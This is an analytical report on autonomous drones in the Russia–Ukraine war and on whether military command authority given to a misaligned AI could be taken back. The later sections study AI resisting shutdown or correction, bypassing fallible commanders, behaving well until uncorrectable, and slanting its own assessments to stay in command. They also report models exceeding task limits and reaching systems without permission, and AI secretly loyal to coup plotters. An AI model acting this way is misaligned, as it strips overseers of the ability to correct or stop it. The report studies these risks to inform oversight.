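The strongest evidence of a drone choosing its own target concerns the Russian V2U, which carries a small, powerful computer and image-recognition software. Drones that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile-phone modems. Those recovered in October and November had no means of communication, so an operator could not have picked a target during the flight or called off an attack. CSIS concludes that the V2U is probably fully autonomous.

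In May 2025, seven Russian V2U drones reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. But the V2Us recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator, rather than the drones' own software, might have redirected the group. It is also unclear how many V2Us Russia has launched.

The Ukrainian example rests largely on the account of one drone engineer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy. He told New Scientist that ten quadcopters with no link to a pilot killed "a couple of soldiers" and hit a truck near Bakhmut in 2024, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the report as unconfirmed. McAuliffe questions whether drones programmed before launch really selected their targets. She also cites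 former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov, who said Ukraine had used a drone in Crimea that could choose targets without a pilot but was not yet in mass production.

Ukraine's defense ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stages of an interception, according to the state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media. The same article says Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous weapons, so the rule may be narrower than it sounds. Janes, the defense publisher Rozouvan writes for, lists the Hornet as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously, which adds to the doubt. Crews may still choose each target before the software takes over, but the source who described the strikes didn't say so.

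Errors are common whether a person or software chooses the target. UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) reports that Rob Lee, an American expert on the Russian military, told the BBC that automatic recognition still makes many mistakes. In July a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia after operators chose the general area and software chose the point of impact.

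### Interceptors and ground robots

Interceptors are small drones that chase and destroy other drones. Ukraine's forces received twice as many in the first four months of 2026 as in all of 2025, Fedorov said in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine doubled all of 2025's interceptor drones in just four months* (2026). UNITED24 Media credits them with nearly 30 percent of aerial kills. It also gives a success rate of "as high as" 95 percent with AI assistance, but this best result is little guide to a typical night's performance.

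Ukraine's ground robots are common but mostly not autonomous. They completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. The Public's *Since the start of 2026 the Ministry of Defence has procured more* (2026) reports that the ministry has ordered more than 22,000 robots this year, nearly double the 2025 total, and that most are for carrying supplies. Ukraine's Arms Monitor claims that ground robots already do about 80 percent of front-line logistics, but this figure would be very difficult to check.

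On 2 December, Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reported that a Ukrainian brigade had tested AI navigation for ground robots in combat, and described the mission as the first of its kind in the world. That claim may be promotional, but if it is even roughly right, people drove nearly all earlier missions by remote control. Remotely controlled robots keep soldiers out of danger but still need operators.

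### What a ceasefire does to the reasons for autonomy

Jamming is the main reason drones use terminal guidance. Both armies fill the front with radio noise that cuts the link between pilot and drone, often in the last seconds of flight, when the drone is low and close to the enemy's jammers. Software that has already locked onto a target can keep steering the drone without the link. Pilots can instead control the drone through a long optical fiber, which jammers can't affect, but the fiber adds weight and limits range.

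If the shooting stops, both sides will probably jam less, and pilots will more often have a working link, making it easier for them to approve each target. But the earlier ceasefires in Donbas suggest that some jamming would continue. After 2014, monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) flew their own drones along the line and regularly reported interference with them. An army would also assume that the next war will begin with heavy jamming, and it would want drones that can cope with it on the first day.

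The other wartime cause is a lack of soldiers. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that front-line Ukrainian units were often at 50 to 60 percent of authorized strength, and some were at 30 percent. In places no more than 12 fighters held 5 to 10 kilometers of front. About 200,000 troops were absent without leave, and analysts put the overall shortfall at 300,000. Ukraine has filled part of the gap with drones, ground robots, sensors and mines.

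A ceasefire could make this shortage worse, since many soldiers have served for years and will want to go home, while the line will still need watching. But watching it takes relatively few people. Suppose the front is 1,200 km long and a two-person drone crew can watch 2 km of it. If each place on watch takes five people to fill, as in the earlier lookout example, Ukraine would need 6,000 people (600 crews × 2 places × 5 people). If software that flags movement let each crew watch 10 km, it would need 1,200. That would free 4,800 people, which is useful but less than one percent of an army of 800,000.

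A sudden attack is the harder problem because Ukraine would need thousands of skilled pilots within hours, and many would have left the army or lost their skills. In the earlier illustration of demobilization, only 26 of 100 trained operators remained after five years. Terminal guidance helps because, as Breaking Defense notes, an ordinary FPV can miss if the pilot is tired, shaking or badly trained. A recalled reservist is much more useful if he only has to pick the target and press a button than if he has to steer.

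A shortage of practiced pilots is a reason to automate a drone's steering, and that reason gets stronger in peacetime. The case for letting the drone choose its target depends mostly on having no link to its operator, and a ceasefire weakens that case. Interceptors are an exception, because when several hundred drones arrive in one night, there can be too few people to approve every shot even if every link works.

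### Who would want to keep the drones

Ukraine and Russia have already created permanent drone forces. Ukraine established its Unmanned Systems Forces as a separate branch in June 2024. In February 2025 it combined five of its best drone units in the Drone Line, which is meant to stop all enemy activity in a strip 10 to 15 km deep, according to OSW (2025), a Warsaw research institute. Russia established its own Unmanned Systems Forces in 2025 and may open an academy for them as early as 2027. An academy would matter more than the branch's name because it would produce officers whose whole careers depend on drones. The US Army closed its Rapid Equipping Force, which had no school or career path of its own, six years after calling it permanent.

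The Ukrainian effort lost an important sponsor when Fedorov, who had promoted it as defense minister, left the post, but the loss has done no obvious damage. Euronews' *Military shake-up poses little threat to Ukraine's ongoing drone revolution* (2026) expected the August changes in the military leadership to do little harm.

Drone manufacturers will still want orders after a ceasefire. Ukraine had seven drone companies when Russia invaded and now has 500, according to Forces News' *Ukraine is winning the AI drone race*. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026) reports that contracts in the first half of 2026 were worth twice those of a year earlier. Much of this money buys first-person-view (FPV) drones, which an army uses up like ammunition. If Ukraine needed only a tenth as many for training and reserves, manufacturers would lose nine-tenths of those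 sales almost at once. Few would survive on the remaining sales, and those that did would look for something else to sell.

Software is a likely candidate for postwar upgrades because an army can add it to drones it already owns. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) reports that Ukrainian defense technology firms raised about $129 million in 2025, with the largest investments in AI and software. It also reports that AI in the field still mainly operates with a person in the loop. Investors who want a return after the war will press for upgrades, which could benefit these firms much as each extension of Maven has benefited Palantir.

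Exports could replace some domestic orders. Ukraine largely stopped selling weapons abroad after the invasion, but in September 2025 Zelensky announced that it would allow controlled exports. The United States has reportedly installed Sky Map, a Ukrainian system that combines radar with more than 10,000 acoustic sensors, at an air base in Saudi Arabia, according to the *Unmanned Tech Brief Inaugural Edition* from Ukraine's Arms Monitor. Ukraine has also offered to share battlefield data with Britain. Recognition software is trained on combat footage, which no country at peace can produce in such quantities. The footage costs little to keep, but it will become less useful as armies change their vehicles and camouflage.

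Russia also has civilian reasons to keep its drone industry. A draft strategy sets a target of 130,000 unmanned aircraft a year by 2030, and the government expects the country to need a million drone specialists by then. Russia may well miss these targets, but they give a Russian drone factory a better chance of government support after the war than the maker of the Bat bomb had in 1945.

Fear of another war may outweigh all of this. Lee expects Russia to build more long-range Geran drones and cheap cruise missiles in 2027 and to put AI into them. Ukraine would have no reason to assume that Russia had dropped that plan because of a ceasefire, and Russian officers could argue that they had no reason to assume Ukraine's strikes on Russia's oil industry were over.

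### Who would cut them back

Finance ministries are the most consistent opponents of drone spending. Ukraine relies on foreign aid, and its donors may give less once the fighting stops. Cuts will probably reduce the number of drones before they affect the software, because the software saves labor, like other devices that have survived smaller budgets.

Safety rules will matter more as civilians return to the sky. Ukraine closed its airspace to airliners on the day of the invasion. Today almost anything that crosses the front at night is hostile, but after a settlement the same airspace would also contain police helicopters, air ambulances and farmers' drones. A larger share of an autonomous interceptor's shots would then be mistakes, as with Patriot in 2003. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* worries that an error during a 200-km flight could turn an attack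 drone against friendly troops or civilians. Regulators could keep autonomous interceptors out of civilian corridors or require an operator to approve their shots there. Russia plans digital traffic control for drones by 2030, which would make such rules easier to apply.

A settlement might also limit forces directly. An American draft in November 2025 would have capped Ukraine's armed forces at 600,000 people, and the 20-point version a month later allowed 800,000. Such a cap gives a military a reason to automate, because robots don't count as soldiers. Limits on drones would be easier to verify if they covered flights or range rather than software, because software limits raise the same verification problem as in the treaty talks.

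In July 2020, negotiators agreed to ban both sides in Donbas from operating aerial vehicles of any kind. Monitors kept seeing drones, and in October 2021 Ukraine used a Turkish-made Bayraktar drone to destroy a howitzer that it said had been shelling its troops. Drones are much cheaper and more numerous now, so another ban would need monitors with their own sensors and permission to publish what they find.

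Foreign buyers could have more influence than diplomats over whether an operator must choose a drone's targets. A drone that attacks only what an operator has chosen avoids the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons. TAF Industries' Kolibri drone can already work this way. A module the company has added marks possible targets, and the drone attacks after the operator confirms, according to UA.NEWS's *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module*. A company hoping to sell to NATO countries has a reason to make this the standard version, though it could still sell a less restricted one at home or to buyers that don't require an operator's confirmation.

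### Three possible outcomes

The table gives judgments, not findings. They describe the situation about two years after the fighting stops in the two peace scenarios, and about six months after it resumes in the renewed-war scenario. An armed standoff seems the most likely ending because Ukraine has offered to stop on the current front line while the two governments remain far apart on territory.

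| | Armed standoff | Settlement with force limits | Renewed fighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment | Both armies keep terminal guidance and update it | Fewer attack drones near the line, more sensors, interceptors and ground robots behind it | Factories that survived return to wartime production |
| Operating mode | People approve attacks on ground targets; interceptors get more freedom | Much the same, with software doing more of the patrolling | More drones choose targets when links fail |
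| Authority | Senior commanders approve strikes across the line | Military flights in the buffer zone need the monitors' consent | Crews recover their freedom to fire, and Ukraine relaxes its ban on full autonomy |
| Organization | Separate drone services survive with fewer people | Drone services shrink less than the infantry | Both services expand and recall former pilots |

The prediction about operating mode in a standoff depends on both governments fearing that one drone that picked the wrong target could restart the war. That fear would give them a strong reason to keep a person involved. Ukraine could do this fairly easily with software that already has a confirmation step. Russia's recent V2Us have no modem and therefore no approval setting to go back to, so Russia would have to refit them, store them or keep them away from the line. The prediction about operating mode would be wrong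 if investigators recovered drones without any communications link from repeated attacks during the ceasefire, and the government responsible kept using them. The prediction about organization would be wrong if either country dissolved its drone service into the army within two years.

The least certain prediction is that limits on troop numbers under a settlement would lead to more automation. Ukraine might instead save money by cutting drone units as deeply as the rest of its army, especially if Western troops helped guard the line. Such cuts would be visible in budget and staffing figures. A settlement that limited autonomy itself and let inspectors examine the drones would be a better test of the whole approach. If both armies complied for two years, that would show that software is easier to control than the treaty talks suggest.

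Renewed fighting would bring back the jamming, and neither army would have to invent anything to respond with more autonomy. The V2U shows that Russia is willing to remove the operator, and Azhnyuk told NPR that Ukraine would lose if Russia let AI make decisions in its attacks and Ukraine refused to do the same in its defense. A ban in ministry rules would probably not last long under that pressure. Still, the armies might keep operators for technical reasons. If fiber-optic cables or better radios kept most links working, and recognition software kept confusing trucks with buses, commanders would gain little from drones that chose their own targets. After six months of renewed fighting, wreckage would give a fair indication of whether operators were still in use, because a drone built to work with one carries a radio or a spool of fiber.

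## Whether command authority given to a misaligned AI could be taken back

No operator can call off a Russian V2U drone that has no modem, but the drone can attack only once. A headquarters would face a longer-lasting problem if it let an AI system plan operations, choose targets or command units and the system turned out to be *misaligned*, meaning that it pursued aims its operators did not intend and would reject. The case is hypothetical, since no government says it has given an AI that much authority, and the pledges on nuclear weapons would leave at least the decision to use them with people.

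Suppose a country under invasion trains a system to destroy as much of the enemy's army as possible, because its generals think this is the quickest way to a tolerable peace. During the war, the system's aim and the generals' aim lead to nearly the same orders, so the difference between them is hard to see. The system performs well and the generals give it more authority, until by the last year it can order artillery strikes across a whole sector. Then the two governments agree on a ceasefire. The generals now want the fighting to stop, but the system still treats every enemy vehicle within range as a target.

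To take back an AI system's authority, the generals need the legal right to cancel it, the practical ability to run the sector without the system, and somebody willing to give the order. The legal right is usually the easiest part, since a commander who delegated a power can normally take it back. But an order with no end date, much like an emergency power, stays in force until somebody cancels it.

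### How the Pentagon removed Claude

The Pentagon removed an AI model from wartime use in 2026 because of a dispute over contract terms, not over the model's aims. The American company Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the government and military since 2024. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that the military would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command". On 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Hegseth gave his department six months to stop using Claude.

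Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's legal authority in two courts. A judge in California ruled for the company in August, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the court rejected Anthropic's argument that the law required a finding of malice. If that ruling survives Anthropic's challenge, it could make a misaligned model easier to remove, because the Pentagon would not have to find malice in a maker that probably meant no harm.

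Replacing Claude took longer than the engineering suggested. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* cites a source close to Palantir who said that swapping one model for another was simple. But Air Force Times reported in March that Maven used prompts and workflows built with Claude, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the system. A contractor estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel.

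Many of them didn't want to make the change. Some Pentagon users were "slow-rolling" it, and one federal agency's chief information officer planned to do the same, betting that the two sides would settle before the deadline.

Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that the Pentagon was close to moving its classified AI work off Anthropic. On 5 October, more than a month late, the Pentagon told the BBC it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The BBC's sources said the military had been using Claude in operations against Iran the week before, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. In November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said only that it was not using Claude for "war activities" and a few other purposes, according to Freedom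 Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His statement leaves room for some remaining use.

Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent, and that it had no connection to weapons. Nobody reported that the software resisted its removal. The seven months were therefore spent on people, paperwork and the other software built around it, and a system that commanded units would have more of all three. But the removal followed a quarrel over contract terms. If officials had believed Claude was sabotaging operations, they would probably have switched it off within a day and put up with the disruption.

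The Pentagon dropped one supplier but kept the work automated by signing contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI.

### Why a system might not accept correction

Claude's removal is a poor guide to removing a system that resists. Such a system would not be *corrigible*, a term that *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced. A corrigible AI tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault, and it ensures that any new system it creates is also corrigible.

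They argued that an AI would not have this property by default. An agent that chooses whatever action gives the highest expected score on some measure, U, will almost always score higher if it keeps running and keeps pursuing U. The agent would have this incentive even without a fear of death, because it can't finish its task when it is off. In the ceasefire example, the system can't destroy any more vehicles once the generals switch it off. Even if the agent learns that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, letting them correct the mistake still scores badly on U.

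A misaligned system might also behave exactly as its operators wish for as long as they can correct it, a possibility Soares and colleagues mention in a footnote. A good wartime record is therefore less reassuring than it looks.

The system could be rewarded for shutting down, but the reward is hard to set. Suppose the system earns 10 points for carrying on with its task, and there is a 50 percent chance that its operators will press the shutdown button. It can also take an action that lowers this chance to 10 percent, or another that raises it to 90 percent, but either action interferes with the task and reduces the task reward to 9 points. The table gives the system's average score.

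| Reward for shutting down | Leaves the button alone | Makes shutdown less likely | Makes shutdown more likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the system gets no reward for being shut down, it does best by preventing shutdown, but if the reward is 20, it does best by causing it, perhaps by behaving badly enough to alarm its operators. Only a reward close to the value of the task removes both incentives, and in a war that value could change from day to day. Even with the right reward, the system is indifferent to the shutdown button, so it has no reason to keep the button working.

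Soares and colleagues examined several designs and found none that met all their requirements. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has since restated the problem as designing agents that shut down when a shutdown button is pressed, don't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. The last condition makes the problem hard, because a system that does nothing is easy to switch off. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares worked, wrote in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, that the problem was much deeper than they had expected.

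### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from the more hopeful assumption that a robot aims only to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow or forbid it.

Suppose the robot is considering an action that has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40 percent chance of being worth −20. The human knows which it is.

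| The robot's choice | Calculation | Average value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and accept a veto | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the human stops the action only when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot of this kind never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational human to decide, and that it gains whenever it thinks the action could do either good or harm. The gain over its next best choice is the smaller of the benefit it expects from good actions (0.6 × 10 = 6) and the harm it expects a veto to prevent (0.4 × 20 = 8), so here the gain is 6.

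Real commanders make mistakes. If this one judges good and bad actions alike correctly with probability *q*, waiting is worth 14*q* − 8, which beats switching off only when *q* is above 57 percent. For a robot that puts the chance of a good result at 95 percent, acting at once is worth 8.5, so it should wait only for a commander who is right more than 90 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mainly when little is at stake, but they reach a similar conclusion. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. An exhausted staff under missile attack might not be right nine times out of ten either, so even a well-meaning system could have a reason to bypass them.

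The AI loses its reason to defer if it is certain of an aim that differs from the commander's. Suppose an action is worth 10 by the AI's own measure, regardless of its value to the commander, and the commander would veto it 40 percent of the time. Acting at once yields 10, while waiting for the commander's decision yields 6 on average. The AI could still learn from a veto what the commander wants, but this no longer affects its score. The original game doesn't cover this case, because its robot always aims at the human's benefit, so this argument rests on Soares and colleagues.

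They also doubted that uncertainty was enough to make an agent accept correction. They imagined an agent that is unsure how to satisfy people and tries to learn which drugs satisfy them best. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it is uncertain only about the details, and the programmers' mistake is in the part it takes as given.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot becomes less useful when it is more uncertain about its goal than the evidence justifies, and that the loss grows as it has more actions to choose from. An army at war would probably choose a more decisive system. The researchers' model also assumes that the robot can learn about the goal only from the human. They note that a robot with other sources may do better to disable its off switch, gather the information and decide for itself. A command system with access to thousands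 of sensors might be in that position.

### The revocation threshold

Suppose officials suspect that a system is misaligned. Let *p* be the probability that they are right, *L* the loss if a misaligned system stays in command, and *C* the loss from removing the system. They should revoke its authority if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

If leaving a misaligned AI in command would cause a loss of 100 and removing it would cause a loss of 5, removal is justified when the probability of misalignment is above 5 percent. If removal would cause a loss of 40, the threshold is 40 percent. An official who puts the probability at 20 percent would therefore revoke the AI's authority in the first case and leave it in place in the second, on the same evidence.

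The end of a war could first lower and then raise the harm done by removing the system. At the height of the fighting, removal might open a gap in the front. After a ceasefire no attack is coming through that gap, and the officers who used to do the work are still in uniform, so the harm might fall sharply, say from 40 to 5. It would rise again as those officers left and nobody learned their jobs. The least harmful time to take the authority back is therefore soon after the fighting stops. Unfortunately, this is also when the system's reputation is likely to be highest, especially if its side has won, and when few people will want to investigate it.

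These thresholds assume that removal works and that nothing equally risky takes the system's place. If removal had only an even chance of working, it would prevent half the loss on average, and the threshold at a cost of 40 would rise to 80 percent. If officials replaced the system with another AI that had a 10 percent chance of doing the same damage, they should switch only if they thought the first one was more than 50 percent likely to be misaligned.

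People who worry most about AI would object that a loss of 100 is far too low. If a misaligned system could destroy the state, the loss might be 10,000. If the loss from removing the system is 40, the threshold for removal would then drop to 0.4 percent, and almost any suspicion would justify it. That may be right for a system that commands an army, but an official who hears a new suspicion every week can't act on all of them, and would do better never to have granted the system that authority.

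### When the AI supplies the assessments

An official deciding whether to take back command authority from an AI has to estimate probabilities and consequences, and in an automated headquarters, much of the information for those estimates may come from the AI itself. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"* reports that, according to the BBC's sources, Claude and other language models in Maven helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. There is no evidence that any model slanted these reports, but a general who reads only the one-page report would not see what was left out.

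Suppose the true probability that a system is misaligned is 30 percent, leaving a misaligned system in command would cause a loss of 100, and removing the system would cause a loss of 25. The official should revoke its authority, since the expected loss from keeping it is 30. Now suppose the system's summary of recent incidents leaves out a few odd ones, and the official estimates the probability at 27 percent. The system's forecast of how the sector would manage without it is also slightly too pessimistic, which raises the apparent loss from removal to 28. The official keeps the system, although each estimate is off by only three points, an error that few reviewers would notice.

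This could happen without deliberate deception by the AI, because the system and the staff around it might make honest errors that favor its continued use. The Pentagon users who were slow to stop using Claude thought it was better than the alternatives, and they would have given a high estimate of the cost of removing it.

Of the two estimates, the loss from giving up the system is easier to check independently. A headquarters can work without the system for a week and see what goes wrong, whereas inspectors will find little evidence of misalignment if a misaligned system behaves well during the inspection. A week without the system would have some drawbacks, and during a war it might be reckless. It would be much safer during a ceasefire, and it would give officers practice at the old method.

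### Gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups

So far, the choice has belonged to officials who could act if convinced. According to two arguments from 2025, there might be no such officials, or they might be the wrong people to decide.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that ordinary incentives would be enough for people to lose their influence over the main systems of society in small steps, without a sudden advance in AI or an openly hostile machine. If this happened in an army, each transfer of a task to AI would look sensible at the time. The AI might allocate fuel one year, draft plans the next, and later approve strikes because people are too slow. The army would gain little and lose something by reversing any single step, so none would be reversed. The bombers on alert in 1991 could stand down in an afternoon because there was one order to cancel, whereas taking back authority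 from the AI might mean cancelling hundreds of orders, none of them important on its own.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a related path from AI taking over human work to people losing their autonomy, without anybody intending it. A government that depends on soldiers has to take some account of what they will accept, which gives them leverage. Citizens would not have that leverage if the army were made up of machines.

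Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about people who would deliberately use AI to seize power. Today anyone who wants to seize power by force needs armed supporters. Sufficiently capable AI would let a head of state or a general replace them with systems loyal to one person. The leaders of an AI project could also make a system secretly loyal to themselves before the army received it. Or a small group might gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in planning, persuasion or cyberattack.

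Unlike in the ceasefire example, the AI here may be perfectly corrigible, but to the wrong person. If a president holds the legal right to revoke the AI's authority and the AI serves the president, that right protects nobody else. The army would consider a secretly loyal AI misaligned, even if it worked as its builder intended. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing for secret loyalties and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Having several suppliers would also make an AI easier to remove, as the Pentagon found when it had other companies ready to take over from Anthropic.

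### Reasons to expect that people could take it back

Most military automation is too narrow for these arguments to apply. Patriot's automatic mode caused deaths, but it could not consider its own future, and operators could turn it off whenever they chose. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to make a simple agent shut down at the press of a button, and that the difficulty begins only when a system is general enough to consider influencing whether it is shut down. An army that used separate narrow tools for radar, logistics and planning would avoid much of the problem, but would lose some of the speed that made a single command system attractive.

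People also control the power supply, the buildings and the ammunition. A system that orders an artillery strike needs gunners to load the shells, and they can refuse. This is a strong objection today, when even most of Ukraine's ground robots have a human operator. It weakens as machines replace the gunners, the change Davidson and colleagues fear most. Even if people cut the power to a system, they would still have to replace the staff who used to do its work.

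The gradual argument underestimates how often automation stops without anyone having to show that it is dangerous. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that technical progress continues without interruption. Military history supports this criticism, since SAGE shrank when the threat changed and Igloo White closed when its mission ended.

Courts, legislatures, rival services and competing suppliers can all force a user to remove an AI system it wants to keep, but they can also obstruct a removal. The California judge who ruled for Anthropic found that the Pentagon had punished the company for speaking publicly. A supplier whose model was misaligned could bring a similar case, and a court would have to decide whether the model was removed because of the misalignment or to punish the supplier.

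The evidence that an AI might hide an aim for years is much weaker than the evidence that one might exceed its limits. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, several of OpenAI's models took actions that conflicted with the goals of their tasks and reached other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI also found that a newer model often kept trying when it met a restriction, while earlier ones had stopped and gone back to the user. This is a worrying trait in a machine that an army may need to stop. But the models were persisting for hours or days at tasks that people had set, which is different from concealing another aim through a whole war or resisting shutdown in order to survive. The argument of Soares and colleagues requires only a task that shutdown would interrupt, so persistence is the more relevant finding. It is unknown how far that persistence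 would carry over to a command system.

### The developers' pauses of 2026

OpenAI's response to these incidents is the best recent example of a developer stopping its own systems outside a war. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company shut down a service it used for training on 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) says its largest planned training run was still on hold and that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays". The company now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes, which is in effect a very low threshold for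 revocation.

In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in an earlier review. In late October, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reported that OpenAI had told the evaluators it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

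OpenAI's summer pause shows that a developer can stop an advanced system quickly in a competitive industry, even at considerable expense. But OpenAI controlled the training runs, and its customers didn't depend on the work it stopped. The company stressed that the pause did not cover all research, training or products. Withdrawing ChatGPT from everyone who uses it at work would have been closer to the Pentagon's problem, but OpenAI did not attempt that.

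The pauses were also short, and OpenAI, which bore their cost, decided when to end them. A defense ministry that suspended a command system after a ceasefire would be in the same position. It would face pressure to switch the system back on, possibly before outside inspectors had finished their work, and particularly if the enemy was rearming. OpenAI had a visible incident to justify each pause. Generals with only a suspicion about a system that had just helped them survive a war would find the expense much harder to justify.
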